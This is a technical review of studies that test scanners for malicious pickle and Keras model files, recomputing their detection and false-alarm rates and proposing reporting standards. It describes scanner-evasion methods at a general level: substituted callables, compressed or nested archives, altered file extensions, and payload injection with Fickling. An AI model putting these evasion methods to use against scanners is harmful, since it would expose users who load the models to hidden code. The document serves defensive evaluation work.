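Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan from commit 8133836 of its source code. Ali and Case ran release 0.8.8, got the same four counts, and gave the same reasons for the nine misses.

Qin and colleagues' published totals support these results, with the same 16 false alarms on PickleBall's files. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe, five from PickleBall and two that Qin and colleagues had built. It failed to scan two more of PickleBall's malicious files. Qin and colleagues had relabelled another as benign, which left 83 malicious files from PickleBall, and ModelScan caught 76 of them.

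Ohayon and colleagues used another commit, abc4b15, and report that ModelScan flagged every file. A fault in that version could explain this, but the studies contain no other evidence of one. A difference in scoring rules doesn't explain it, because Kellas and colleagues also counted any alert as a detection.

A more likely explanation is that the test script recorded ModelScan's clean reports as failed scans, and the researchers then left out the failures. Ohayon and colleagues recorded each scan as malicious, benign or failed. A clean report could be recorded as failed if the script looked for the "Total Issues" number in each report and clean reports didn't contain one. Suppose that ModelScan raised alarms on 75 malicious and 16 benign files, as it did for Kellas and colleagues. With every clean report left out, only those 91 files would be counted, so the detection and false alarm rates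 would both be 100% even though ModelScan had worked normally.

The published F1 score would not show such a loss. For five of the six existing tools in that comparison, the F1 score is within a hundredth of a percentage point of the score calculated by applying the published rates to all 82 malicious and 255 benign files. But Fickling's rates cannot come from 82 and 255 files, so the researchers must have calculated them from fewer files and scaled the results up. They may have done the same for ModelScan.

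Another test in the same paper also fits this explanation. Ohayon and colleagues ran ModelScan on five more malware files, and it detected four. If the script had counted every report as an alarm, it should have recorded five detections, unless one scan failed. The explanation remains a guess because outsiders can't check how the script handled clean reports. The group released its own collection of files but describes its experiment code as proprietary.

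### PickleScan: whether an unknown import counts

PickleScan produced similar results in both studies. Ohayon and colleagues used version 0.0.30, which cleared 236 benign files and flagged 19. Ali and Case used version 1.0.4, which also cleared 236 but flagged 16. Ohayon and colleagues had three more benign files, which would explain the difference if PickleScan flagged all three. Ali and Case report that PickleScan's 16 false alarms were the same 16 files that ModelScan flagged, all because of `getattr`.

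Qin and colleagues' results imply that PickleScan flagged about 38% of PickleBall's benign files, compared with 6% in Ali and Case's results. They report 177 false alarms among the 706 benign files from other sources. Their overall false positive rate and F1 score imply a total of either 272 or 275 false alarms, which leaves between 95 and 98 for PickleBall's files. However, they found that PickleScan passed no malicious file as safe, whereas Ali and Case counted five misses.

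The scoring rule probably explains both changes, because a study can choose whether to count PickleScan's "suspicious" grade for unlisted imports as an alarm. Ohayon and colleagues took their verdict from the "Infected files" field of PickleScan's report. Ali and Case do not state a rule, but they attribute some of the misses to callables outside PickleScan's list of dangerous imports. Those files would not have been misses if suspicious imports had counted as alarms. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, say existing scanners flag unknown names as well as dangerous ones.

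The number of false alarms also fits this explanation. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, which uses an allowlist, rejected 95 of the same benign files. If PickleScan's alarms include unknown imports, it works much like an allowlist and should flag many of the same models. The lower count of 16 comes from treating PickleScan as a denylist.

Both ways of scoring are reasonable, because the higher false positive rate applies to someone who wants to block every unfamiliar import, and the lower one applies to someone who acts only on imports that PickleScan calls dangerous. But no single setting produced both the lower false positive rate and the record of no misses, so the two results should not be combined.

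### Fickling: three very different results

Qin and colleagues' totals again provide a third result for Fickling, which read all 83 of PickleBall's malicious files and flagged 82 of them, along with nearly every benign file.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay, 2026) reports a similar result on different files. The researchers generated 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped them into 145 families, keeping copies of the same underlying file together. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were benign, and 10 were damaged files without a label. Fickling 0.1.12 gave a verdict on 60 malicious and 50 benign families and flagged all 110.

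Qin and colleagues used Fickling's short default allowlist, while Ohayon and colleagues used its rule-based warnings. This may be why Fickling flagged only 43% of benign files in the tests by Ohayon and colleagues, though they don't say how severe a warning had to be to count as a flag. Neither group mentions turning on the larger allowlist that Fickling's developers compiled for machine-learning models.

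However, a stricter allowlist cannot explain Ali and Case's result. An allowlist strict enough to flag all 252 ordinary models should also flag an attack that imports `os.system`, yet by their count, Fickling missed 82 of the 84 malicious files.

The failed scans that Ali and Case report could produce counts like these, but not under either of the usual scoring rules. If a failed scan counted as a pass, the table would list the benign archives that Fickling couldn't read as correctly cleared, but it lists none. If a failed scan counted as an alarm, the table would list the unreadable malicious files as caught, but it lists only two.

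The counts would make sense if Ali and Case treated every failed scan as a wrong answer, counting it as a false alarm when the file was benign and a miss when it was malicious. Under that rule, the figures mainly show how many files Fickling could not read. Many of the benign models come from libraries built on PyTorch, and Ali and Case say Fickling cannot read PyTorch archives. That makes it less likely that Fickling flagged all the benign files and failed only on malicious ones.

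The software version is unlikely to be the cause. Ali and Case used Fickling 0.1.11 throughout their study, and it caught 33 of the 41 malicious models they found on Hugging Face. Qin and colleagues also show that Fickling can read PickleBall's malicious files in at least one setup. The two groups may have run it differently, for example by giving it a whole archive or only the pickle inside. Ali and Case have published their source code and reproduction scripts, so another researcher could settle the question.

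Ohayon and colleagues' figures are also incomplete. Fickling's detection rate of 88.24% is possible only if the number of malicious files scored is a multiple of 17, so it can be at most 68. That leaves at least 14 of the 82 malicious files without a Fickling verdict. Ohayon and colleagues don't explain why these verdicts are missing or say whether the files resemble those Fickling failed on in Ali and Case's tests.

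### ModelAudit: what counts as a false alarm

Only Ali and Case have tested ModelAudit on this collection. Version 0.2.45 missed two malicious files. One was the mislabelled file, and the other used a function from a third-party package that wasn't on ModelAudit's denylist. ModelAudit had the best detection rate of the four static scanners in their test, but it raised 91 false alarms, more than five times as many as either ModelScan or PickleScan.

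Ali and Case give three causes for the false alarms. ModelAudit matched ordinary dictionaries of model weights to the pattern of a known vulnerability, CVE-2026-24747. It also raised alerts about vulnerabilities in particular software versions, and flagged some parameter names in TorchScript files as dangerous built-in Python functions.

The third cause is a plain error, but the version alerts may be correct even though they count as false alarms here. Ali and Case do not break down the false alarms by cause, so nobody can calculate how many would remain without the version alerts.

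Lan and colleagues tested ModelAudit version 0.2.52, which caught all 70 malicious families but flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. The researchers traced all 60 flags to custom instructions for saving and loading objects, which an attacker could also use. They counted these as false alarms because the files were harmless, but noted that a user with a strict policy might still want the warning.

They sorted alerts by meaning before counting them. They counted an alert as a detection only if it was a warning about the kind of danger being tested, and put remarks about licences or file structure in a separate category. If Ali and Case had done this, ModelAudit would probably have had fewer than 91 false alarms.

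It is slightly uncertain whether both groups used the same tool. Ali and Case cite a repository belonging to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, while Lan and colleagues cite Promptfoo's. The similar version numbers suggest that they did, but the citations alone do not establish it.

### SafePickle on files it was not trained on

Ohayon and colleagues also used PickleBall's files to test SafePickle, their classifier based on the mix of instructions in a pickle, after training it on their own collection. This is a harder test than using held-back files from the same collection, because PickleBall's files come from different libraries and were selected differently.

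The random forest version caught 93.0% of the malicious files but also flagged 100 of the 255 benign ones (39.2%), while PickleScan flagged 19. On the group's own collection, the same kind of classifier had flagged only 3.1% of benign files. The rates probably differ because the classifier was trained on that collection, which seems to contain few ordinary models.

The published F1 score fell from 90.0% to 81.2%, which understates the drop. With 82 malicious files and 255 benign ones, the published rates imply about 76 correct detections, six misses and 100 false alarms. The usual formula then gives an F1 of 152/258, or about 59%, compared with 82.4% on SafePickle's own collection. The detection rates in this test fit 57 malicious files better than 82, and with 57 the score would be about 50%.

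Another row of the same table confirms that the scores are unreliable. A third version of SafePickle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. It caught 57.9% of the malicious files, and its published F1 is 75.1%. At that detection rate, F1 cannot exceed 73.3%, even with no false alarms.

The correction reverses one of the paper's main claims. Ohayon and colleagues report that SafePickle beats PickleBall's loader on PickleBall's own files, by 81.2% to 76.1%. After the correction, SafePickle scores 59% or lower, clearly behind the loader. PickleScan, at 86.8%, beats both. SafePickle is more practical than the loader in that it needs no separate allowlist for each library, but it would give users about twice as many false alarms.

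SafePickle did much better when trained on part of PickleBall's collection and tested on the rest. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 14 malicious and 52 benign files. CatBoost, another method that combines decision trees, caught 13 of the 14 malicious files and raised three false alarms. Its published F1 of 91.4% is again an average over malicious and benign files. Its F1 for malicious files alone, the measure used for PickleScan, is 86.7%, nearly the same as PickleScan's.

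Even that result may be too favorable to SafePickle. Some models appear twice in PickleBall's collection, and others are close relatives from the same library. A random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, so the classifier may label some test files correctly because it was in effect trained on them. PickleScan doesn't have this advantage because it was not trained on the collection.

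Three versions that learned only from benign files and flagged anything unusual did worse, with F1 scores between 40% and 57%.

### What a study needs to publish

Most of these disagreements would be easy to resolve if the studies had published a few more details. A reader who wants to repeat a scanner test, or compare it with another, needs the following:

- **The exact files.** The study should identify each file by a cryptographic hash and give its label, along with any files the researchers removed, added or relabelled. A link to a model hub is not enough. Two of PickleBall's benign models disappeared from Hugging Face before Kellas and colleagues could record their versions, though the group also published an archive of its dataset.
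- **The exact scanner.** This means the repository, the version or commit, and the command or function that the researchers used. For Fickling, it also means saying whether the verdict came from an allowlist or from the safety check.
- **The rule for a verdict.** The study should name the field it read and the grades that counted as an alarm. PickleScan's false positive rate on PickleBall's files can be 6% or about 38%, apparently depending on this rule.
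- **Whole numbers for every outcome.** For malicious and benign files separately, the study should state how many the scanner flagged, passed and failed to scan. Percentages alone conceal missing files.
- **The F1 formula.** The study should say whether F1 covers malicious files only or averages both classes, and use the same version for every tool.
- **The raw scanner output.** With it, other researchers can apply a different rule without running the scanners again.

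Lan and colleagues come closest to this standard. They published hashes of all their files, the scanner versions, the raw output of all 510 scans and the reviewed verdict for each one. They also distinguish between scans that failed, scans that the tool did not support, and scans that finished with a remark unrelated to security.

Their results for ModelScan 0.8.6 show why failed scans need their own counts. Among the families it finished scanning, ModelScan caught all 22 malicious ones and cleared all 45 benign ones, for an F1 of 100%. But it did not finish on another 48 malicious and 20 benign families. Counting those failures as passes lowers F1 to 48%, while counting them as alarms gives an F1 of 88% and a false positive rate of 31%. Lan and colleagues published the counts for each label, so readers can calculate all three scores and choose the one that matches how they treat files that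 fail to scan.

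## Payloads planted in clean models

Studies that use real malware rely on someone's judgment about which files are malicious, and a scanner has often helped to pick those files. Researchers can avoid both problems by inserting a known payload into a copy of each model they believe to be clean, then scanning both versions.

Fickling can make these copies with a one-line command, documented on its PyPI page, that adds Python code of the user's choice to an existing pickle. The code then runs every time somebody loads the file. The rest of the model is unchanged, so any change in a scanner's result must come from the added code.

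Because the files come in pairs, a study can also measure how often the payload itself made the difference. A scanner that raises an alarm for any forbidden import will flag the copy of every clean file that it flags, since an injection only adds imports. If each clean file has one copy, then

share of pairs in which only the copy raises an alarm = recall − FPR.

A scanner that flags every file has perfect recall and an FPR of 100%, so this share is zero.

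The main weakness of the design is that the malicious files are only as varied as the payloads. If a researcher injects the same `os.system` call into 1,000 models, a scanner that compares names with a list will catch either all the copies it can read or none of them, so the 1,000 scans mostly test whether one name is on the list. With five different payloads in equal numbers, such a scanner can only score a multiple of 20%, however many models the researcher uses. The clean originals don't have this problem, because each is a different model that may need different imports.

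### Fickling's machine-learning allowlist

In September 2025, Trail of Bits tested the allowlist it had compiled for Fickling from 3,000 pickle files. Its engineers ran Fickling on clean pickles from public Hugging Face repositories and on a second set, made by injecting payloads into files from the first. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company doesn't give the size of either set or describe the payloads.

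Fickling's perfect detection rate follows almost directly from its use of an allowlist. An injected payload has to import something that can run code, and the engineers had tried to keep every such import off the list. Fickling could have missed a copy only if the engineers had mistakenly allowed a dangerous import or if the software had a bug. The result is a useful check of the software, but it provides little evidence of how well Fickling would detect attacks that use only the listed imports.

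The 99% is more informative, but its meaning depends on whether the clean test files were among the 3,000 files whose imports the engineers had already inspected. Both sets came from public Hugging Face repositories, and Trail of Bits doesn't say whether they overlapped. If the test files were among the 3,000, the 99% would describe how much of the original sample the finished list covers, and the failing 1% would mostly be files with imports the engineers had chosen to reject. If the test files were new, the 99% would estimate how often the list accepts other models from the same source.

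The missing sample size also makes it hard to tell how precise the false alarm rate is. One false alarm in 100 files and 30 in 3,000 are both 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.03% to 5.4% for the first and about 0.7% to 1.4% for the second.

PickleBall's 252 benign files give a rough check on how well the 99% figure applies to other models. Ali and Case traced ModelScan's 16 false alarms on these files to `getattr`. Trail of Bits' rules bar `getattr` from the allowlist, so a list that follows them must refuse at least those 16 files, or 6.3%. This doesn't contradict the 99%, because PickleBall's researchers chose their files by library and the company apparently did not. But a user who mostly downloads models of the affected kinds should expect many more refusals than one in a hundred.

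Later studies found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model, but none of them seems to have used the machine-learning allowlist, so they don't contradict the company's figure. Qin and colleagues, for example, used a much shorter default list. According to the PyPI page, a program has to call `activate_safe_ml_environment()` to switch on the machine-learning list, whereas the command `fickling --check-safety` runs the general safety check. That check looks for signs of tampering, such as a call to `eval` or a result that the pickle computes but never uses.

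The general check is the obvious choice for a researcher with a folder of suspicious files, because the allowlist works only when a program loads them. One advantage of checking at load time is that the machine-learning framework finds the pickle inside the archive, so Fickling only has to check what Python then tries to import.

None of these studies confirms the company's figure, though. When run from the command line, Fickling uses a general check that may flag many more harmless files than the company reported and miss some attacks.

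The false positive rate of the machine-learning allowlist will also change over time. Trail of Bits says it will keep expanding the list, and users can add their own imports. Each addition removes some false alarms, but a careless one could let an attack through.

### Several payloads in three formats

In *Detecting AI Pickling*, a research paper from the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, Nice (2026) tested whether an organisation can rely on a scanner to approve outside models before its staff use them. The test used clean and poisoned models saved in three common ways. The payloads used several families of high-risk pickle instructions.

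Nice compared ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and `pickletools`. `pickletools`, which comes with Python, lists the instructions in a pickle but doesn't identify which are dangerous, so anyone who uses it as a scanner has to supply a rule for what to flag. A rule that flags every import or call will flag most ordinary models.

The tools could detect injected code in this collection, but some flagged too many benign models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail policy based on a single tool is brittle.

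Testing a scanner on several formats and payloads helps to explain why it misses files, as well as count how many it misses. Suppose a researcher takes ten models, saves each in three formats and plants four payloads in turn, which gives 120 poisoned files. A scanner that can't open one of the formats misses 40 of them (33%), and a scanner whose denylist lacks one of the payloads misses 30 (25%). The first scanner needs better file-reading code and the second needs a longer denylist, but their overall detection rates wouldn't show this. Those rates also depend on how often the researcher used each format. If a company stored all its models in the format the first scanner can't open, that scanner would miss every poisoned file there instead of 33% of them.

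An organisation could run several scanners and reject a file if any of them flags it. This reduces misses when the scanners miss different files, but it also combines their false alarms. Hugging Face similarly bases a file's final label on the most severe verdict from its scanners.

### Harmless and harmful versions of a Keras layer

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners on malicious files and on clean files made with the same unusual feature. This comparison is stricter than most injection tests, in which the clean file contains nothing like the payload, so a scanner can do well by reacting to anything unusual.

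The files were models for Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. Keras lets developers write a custom step, called a Lambda layer, in ordinary Python, and it can store the compiled code inside the saved model. The researchers built one model with a Lambda layer that did nothing, one with a Lambda layer that opened a command shell, and one without a Lambda layer. They saved each in both the newer `.keras` format and the older HDF5 format, and uploaded all six files with Hugging Face's permission.

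| Lambda layer | Format | PickleScan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | HDF5 | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | no issue | safe |
| None | `.keras` | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | no issue | safe |
| Harmless | HDF5 | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | unsafe | unsafe |
| Harmless | `.keras` | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | unsafe | unsafe |
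| Opens a shell | HDF5 | not a pickle | no issue | no result | unsafe | unsafe |
| Opens a shell | `.keras` | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | unsafe | unsafe |

JFrog's scanner gave the same verdict to all four Lambda models, two harmless and two harmful. According to Digregorio and colleagues, its report even described the harmless ones as containing malicious code. Protect AI's scanner did worse. It called both harmless models suspicious, passed one harmful model and returned no result for the other. PickleScan treated every file as outside its scope, and ClamAV found no issue in any of them.

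JFrog's scanner correctly flagged two malicious models but also flagged the two harmless Lambda models, so half of its alarms were false. Without those harmless models in the test, the scanner would have appeared to make no errors. Six files are too few to estimate how often scanners miss malicious files or raise false alarms on the hub, where the false alarm rate would depend on how many harmless models use Lambda layers. But the test shows that neither commercial scanner could tell these harmless layers from the harmful ones, which adding more ordinary models without Lambda layers would not have revealed.

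The missing result for HDF5 is probably the more serious of Protect AI's two failures. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, which blocks Lambda code in `.keras` files. When the researchers tested HDF5 files, Keras ignored the setting without warning, so the harmful layer could run even if the user had explicitly turned safe mode on. The Keras developers fixed this in version 3.11.3.

The group also uploaded files that exploited security flaws it had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library. It uploaded them several weeks after the flaws became public and did not disguise them. One Keras file named a Python function for running programs as if it were a layer of the network. Protect AI's scanner labelled the file unsafe under a rule for this kind of threat, while JFrog's found no issue.

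Protect AI's scanner also flagged a second Keras attack as suspicious, but only because the file had a Lambda layer, and the same rule had flagged the Lambda layer that did nothing. A study that counted this alert as a detection would overstate the scanner's ability to identify attacks, because harmless models can also have Lambda layers. JFrog's scan of the attack file never left the queue, even after a second upload.

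Two Skops attacks received the final label "safe", although none of the scanners supported the format. JFrog returned "not a model" and PickleScan returned "not a pickle", from which an attentive user could at least infer that neither had really checked the file. Protect AI returned "no issue", the same result it gives for a file it has examined and cleared. Anyone who calculates error rates from these labels will count that result as a miss, although it is a gap in coverage. The risk is the same for a user who sees "safe" and loads the file. In the group's survey, 39 of 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models said that downloading from a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable.

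A third Skops test used an ordinary malicious pickle with a `.skops` extension. PickleScan labeled it "not a pickle", but the two commercial scanners caught it. When Digregorio and colleagues then uploaded the same file with other extensions, PickleScan flagged it as `.h5`, `.onnx`, `.pkl` or `.pt`, but not as `.json`, `.skops` or `.keras`. A test that used only poisoned files with standard extensions would have missed this problem.

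### ModelAudit's run of 100 models

Promptfoo tried to remove false alarms from ModelAudit by scanning real models and correcting each mistake it found. Chhabria gives examples in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*. The same scikit-learn model produces different instructions depending on which tool saves it, and a new version of Python can change them again. ONNX models may keep their weights in a separate file, and the reference to that file can look like an attempt to reach a forbidden folder.

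After several rounds of fixes, the company had scanned more than 1,000 models in 14 formats, and a final regression run on 100 models produced no false positives. It later added 12 scanning modules and tested more than 200 further models, again with no false positives. The introduction to the same post describes ModelAudit as "validated against thousands of real models with zero false positives". That claim is much broader than the details support, because the earlier rounds did produce false positives that the company had to fix.

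A regression run checks that recent changes haven't broken anything that used to work, so it normally reuses files the developers already know. Chhabria doesn't say whether the 100 models had appeared in earlier rounds. If they had, the run shows that the fixes worked on those models, but it can't show how often ModelAudit will wrongly flag a new model.

An invented example shows why. A scanner wrongly flags 60 of 1,000 harmless models. These false alarms have 25 different causes, 15 of which affect only one model each. The developers fix all 25 and scan the same models again, and the false positive rate falls from 6% to zero. But since 15 causes turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next model will bring a new cause is about the number of causes seen once divided by the number of models, here 15/1,000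 = 1.5%. The fixes helped, but the false positive rate on new models would be about 1.5% rather than the zero measured in the second scan.

Fixing false alarms can also create misses, because the usual remedy is to make a rule less strict. A run on only harmless models can't reveal those misses. Planting the same attacks in the 100 models would help, because the developers could then check after every change that ModelAudit still caught them.

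If the 100 models had instead been a fresh random sample, the result would put a limit on the error rate. With a false positive rate of *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

| Harmless files scanned without a false alarm | Upper 95% bound on the FPR |
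|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even in the best case, a scanner that raises no false alarms on 100 clean models could still have a false positive rate of about one in 33. The bound for any one format is much weaker. If the 100 models were spread evenly over the 14 formats, each format would have about seven, and a scanner that raised no false alarms on those seven could still have a false positive rate of 35% for that format. Closely related models weaken the bound further because they tend to pass or fail together.

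The first row of the table applies to another of Promptfoo's tests. In *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, Webster compared the two scanners on 11 files. Five were pickles, and only one of those was a benign model, which is too few for a useful false positive rate. Chhabria gives the score of an 11-file comparison as 16 issues for ModelAudit and three for ModelScan, but one file can produce several issues, and a scanner that raises more alerts will always score higher on this measure. The test files also included three configuration files, a type that ModelScan doesn't cover, according to Promptfoo's own comparison of formats.

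Independent tests of ModelAudit found far more false alarms than Promptfoo did, including 91 on PickleBall's 252 benign files (36%). If the rate were the same on the models that Promptfoo sampled, the probability of no false alarms in 100 independent scans would be less than one in a billion billion, so chance can't explain the difference. The models, the software version or the definition of a false alarm must have differed.

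The later studies very likely tested the same tool. Chhabria says PickleScan, Fickling and ModelScan lack vulnerability rules like those behind some of the false alarms. Chhabria calls ModelAudit's approach "allowlist-first", so it may combine an allowlist with the denylist that Ali and Case mention. It is harder to tell whether the studies tested the same version, because Promptfoo doesn't say which one it used for the 100-model run.

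Part of the difference is probably due to how each source defines a false alarm. A sample report in Chhabria's post includes a warning that a model is affected by a flaw in older versions of PyTorch. Promptfoo presents the warning as a useful finding, but Ali and Case counted version warnings on benign files as false positives.

Some of the detections that the post counts as successes are also open to question. Chhabria lists three pickle models as true positives that several other scanners missed, although ClamAV had marked all three as suspicious. In one, a handwriting-recognition model, ModelAudit flagged an object of the class `__main__.ImageTokenizer`, where `__main__` is the program loading the file. The pickle holds only the name of the class, so it can create the object only if the user's own program already defines that class.

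The other two are GPT-style language models. They also refer to classes in `__main__`, and they call a PyTorch function, `torch.storage._load_from_bytes`, that loads a second piece of saved data from inside the first. An attacker could hide a harmful payload there, so a warning is reasonable. But Chhabria doesn't identify one in any of the three files, and a study that requires one to label a file malicious would count all three alerts as false alarms.

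## Samples built to slip past scanners

Researchers who plant payloads in clean models usually don't try to hide them, but an attacker may. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are free to download, so an attacker can scan a malicious file and alter it repeatedly until no alarm appears before uploading it. Several research groups have searched for alterations that evade the scanners, and later studies have turned the results into tests.

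A test that uses samples built to slip past scanners measures the share of known evasion variants that a scanner catches. A variant is one way of getting an attack past a scanner, usually represented by a single file. A high share means that the scanner can handle many kinds of disguise. The share is a poor guide to the false negative rate for the files that users download, because researchers don't choose the variants according to how often attackers use them.

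### Twenty-nine published variants

Ali and Case assembled 29 variants to test ModelShield, their tool that runs a model and watches what it does. Twenty-five came from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, in which Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that existing scanners missed 19 of 22 ways in which common frameworks load pickles, and that the best scanner missed 89% of 133 little-known callables. The other four came from work by Zhu and colleagues on TensorFlow models.

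The variants fall into three classes. In the first, the attacker replaces a notorious function with a less familiar one that can do the same harm. In the second, the attacker uses an obviously dangerous function, but the file's packaging or structure may keep the scanner from reading it, even though the framework loads the file normally. The third class consists of TensorFlow attacks, which contain no pickle and misuse operations that TensorFlow provides.

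| Class | Variants | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted callables | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Packaging | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| TensorFlow operations | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |

ModelShield caught all 29 samples. Ali and Case had designed them to perform a harmful action that a runtime monitor could observe, so the test favored ModelShield.

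Five of the 15 "substitutions" involve no disguise, because they use standard denylist targets such as `os.system` and `eval`. All four scanners caught all five. Of the ten real substitutions, ModelScan caught two, PickleScan six, ModelAudit nine and Fickling all ten. ModelAudit's only failure here was a scan that hung, which a user would probably notice.

The packaging class also includes an ordinary uncompressed pickle, which every scanner caught, and the ZIP archive that PyTorch now uses by default. ModelScan and Fickling both missed the attack in the ZIP archive. Fickling's miss fits its known trouble with PyTorch archives, but ModelScan's miss is odd, because it caught a pickle in a ZIP file when Ohayon and colleagues tested it. Ali and Case don't explain ModelScan's miss. The cause may have been the payload or the file's name rather than the archive.

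In the packaging scores, a file that a scanner cannot read counts as a miss, but Qin and colleagues left such files out of their false negative rates.

### When an alert counts as a detection

ModelScan flagged two of the four TensorFlow attacks because they contained operations for calling another computer. ModelAudit flagged all four because they contained operations that save or restore a model's weights. But both scanners raised the same alerts on harmless models with the same operations, so Ali and Case counted none of these alerts as detections. PickleScan and Fickling don't support the TensorFlow format.

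This rule is sensible because an alert that appears with or without an attack doesn't help a user decide whether a file is safe. Under the usual rule, which counts any alert on a malicious file, ModelAudit would have scored four out of four, raising its total from 19 to 23 of 29. ModelScan's total would have risen from 9 to 11.

Ali and Case don't report a matching check for the 25 pickle variants. Fickling's perfect score on substituted callables would be less impressive if it also flagged harmless pickles built in a similar way. *ShadowPickle* reports that its most evasive attack escaped detection in 63% of scans across five tools. In its tests, Fickling flagged all 3,000 malicious files but also 2,834 of 3,000 benign ones (94%), which suggests that it might flag those harmless pickles too. A scanner that flags nearly every file will catch nearly every new evasion technique, even if it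 can't recognise any of them.

In the same study, PickleScan caught none of the 3,000 malicious files when the researchers ran it themselves. When they uploaded examples to Hugging Face, the hub's PickleScan marked two of the three kinds of attack as "suspicious", its middle grade, because they imported names that were not on its allowlist. If those examples are typical, counting "suspicious" as an alarm would raise PickleScan's detection rate from zero to about two thirds.

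The study's 3,000 benign files can't show how many false alarms this would add, because the researchers kept only models that Hugging Face's scanners, including PickleScan, had not flagged.

### Wrapped files and five malware samples

Ohayon and colleagues tested their classifier, SafePickle, on ten files they recreated from the work of Liu and colleagues. Nine wrapped a malicious pickle in an archive or compressed file, and the tenth was a plain pickle for comparison. All the tools caught the plain pickle. The table shows their results on the nine wrapped files and on a separate set of five real malware files.

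| Tool | Wrapped files caught (of 9) | Malware files caught (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SafePickle, random forest | 9 | 5 |
| SafePickle, CatBoost | 8 | 5 |
| SafePickle, autoencoder | 1 | 5 |
| PickleScan | 1 | 4 |
| ModelScan | 1 | 4 |
| Fickling | 0 | 1 |
| ClamAV | 0 | 0 |
| VirusTotal lookup | 0 | 0 |

PickleScan and ModelScan detected only the pickle in a single ZIP archive and failed to scan the other eight wrapped files. SafePickle's autoencoder detected the same file, but it scanned the other eight and classified them as benign. That is arguably worse for a user, who would see a clean result instead of an error.

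The random forest's perfect score shows that SafePickle can unpack all nine formats. The test included no harmless wrapped files, so it didn't measure whether the classifier can tell them from harmful ones. The same random forest flagged 39% of the harmless models in PickleBall's collection, so it could well flag many harmless compressed models too.

The five malware files are closer to what users might meet, but four of them came from a single incident, in which somebody uploaded pickle and PyTorch versions of two models with deliberately damaged pickles. The researchers chose the fifth because Hugging Face's scanners had missed it. They write that ClamAV had marked this file as suspicious, but their own ClamAV run caught none of the five.

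The sample is so small that the gap between PickleScan and SafePickle is a single detection. Four detections out of five files give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%, assuming the files are independent. But four of the files are related, and counting them as one incident would leave only two cases.

### How the list of variants sets the score

An evasion test counts each variant once, so a weakness that researchers have split into many variants affects the result more than a weakness with only one variant.

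Five of Ali and Case's ten packaging variants are pickles compressed with Joblib, each using a different method. All four scanners missed all five, apparently because none of them unpacks compressed Joblib files. These misses could be counted as five failures or one, and the weight given to each class is also a choice, so the table shows the overall scores under several reasonable rules.

| Scanner | All 29 equal | Six undisguised cases left out | Joblib compressions counted once | Three classes weighted equally | TensorFlow alerts counted |
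|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 31% | 13% | 36% | 22% | 38% |
| PickleScan | 48% | 35% | 56% | 34% | 48% |
| Fickling | 62% | 52% | 72% | 43% | 62% |
| ModelAudit | 66% | 57% | 76% | 48% | 79% |

ModelScan's score varies by a factor of three although its output never changes. The scanners rank in the same order in all five columns, but a different mix of variants could change that order. Fickling did slightly better than ModelAudit on substituted callables and worse on packaging. If there were three times as many substitutions and detection rates stayed the same, Fickling would lead ModelAudit by 48 detections to 47.

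The 19 loading routes that Liu and colleagues found scanners miss overlap in a similar way. Thirteen involve a TAR archive, alone or combined with other packaging, and the other six are single compressed files. A scanner that learned to open TAR archives and common compression formats at any depth could detect all 19. The count of 19 missed routes out of 22 is correct, but it makes the problem sound more varied than it is.

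An average evasion rate also depends on which scanners it includes. *ShadowPickle* reports a 63% average for five tools tested on 1,000 files with its hardest attack. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the files, PyTorch's weights-only unpickler caught 39, ModelTracer caught 821 and Fickling caught all 1,000. The average would be 79% without Fickling and 54% without ModelScan. For someone who relies on PickleScan alone, the evasion rate on these files is 100%.

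As in other tests with planted payloads, the number of files overstates the evidence about name-based scanners. The 3,000 malicious files used only 22 different imports, so PickleScan's score of zero out of 3,000 is effectively zero out of 22.

### Why old evasion sets become easy

Once researchers publish a technique, scanner developers can add a rule for it. Samples that use that technique then become easier to catch, even if the scanner is no better at catching the next one.

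The ten real substitutions in Ali and Case's test show this happening. In the preprint of *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) had tested the same ten callables on older versions of the scanners. PickleScan 0.0.26 caught one and ModelScan 0.8.5 caught none. In Ali and Case's test, PickleScan 1.0.4 caught six and ModelScan 0.8.8 caught two. Ali and Case made their own samples, so differences between the files may explain some of the increase, but longer denylists probably explain most of it.

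Scanners don't improve at the same pace. Liu and colleagues found an error that could crash both PickleScan and ModelScan when they read a certain kind of malformed pickle. When Ali and Case later tested this attack, PickleScan caught it and ModelScan still missed it. *ShadowPickle* reports a similar result for an older trick, which hides the payload in a second pickle behind the first. PickleScan, which its developers had patched by then, caught all five samples, while ModelScan caught none.

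A patch may also reach only one of a company's products. Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after Liu and colleagues reported the Joblib compression problem and others. But Ali and Case tested a version of ModelScan, the company's open-source tool, and it missed every compressed Joblib file.

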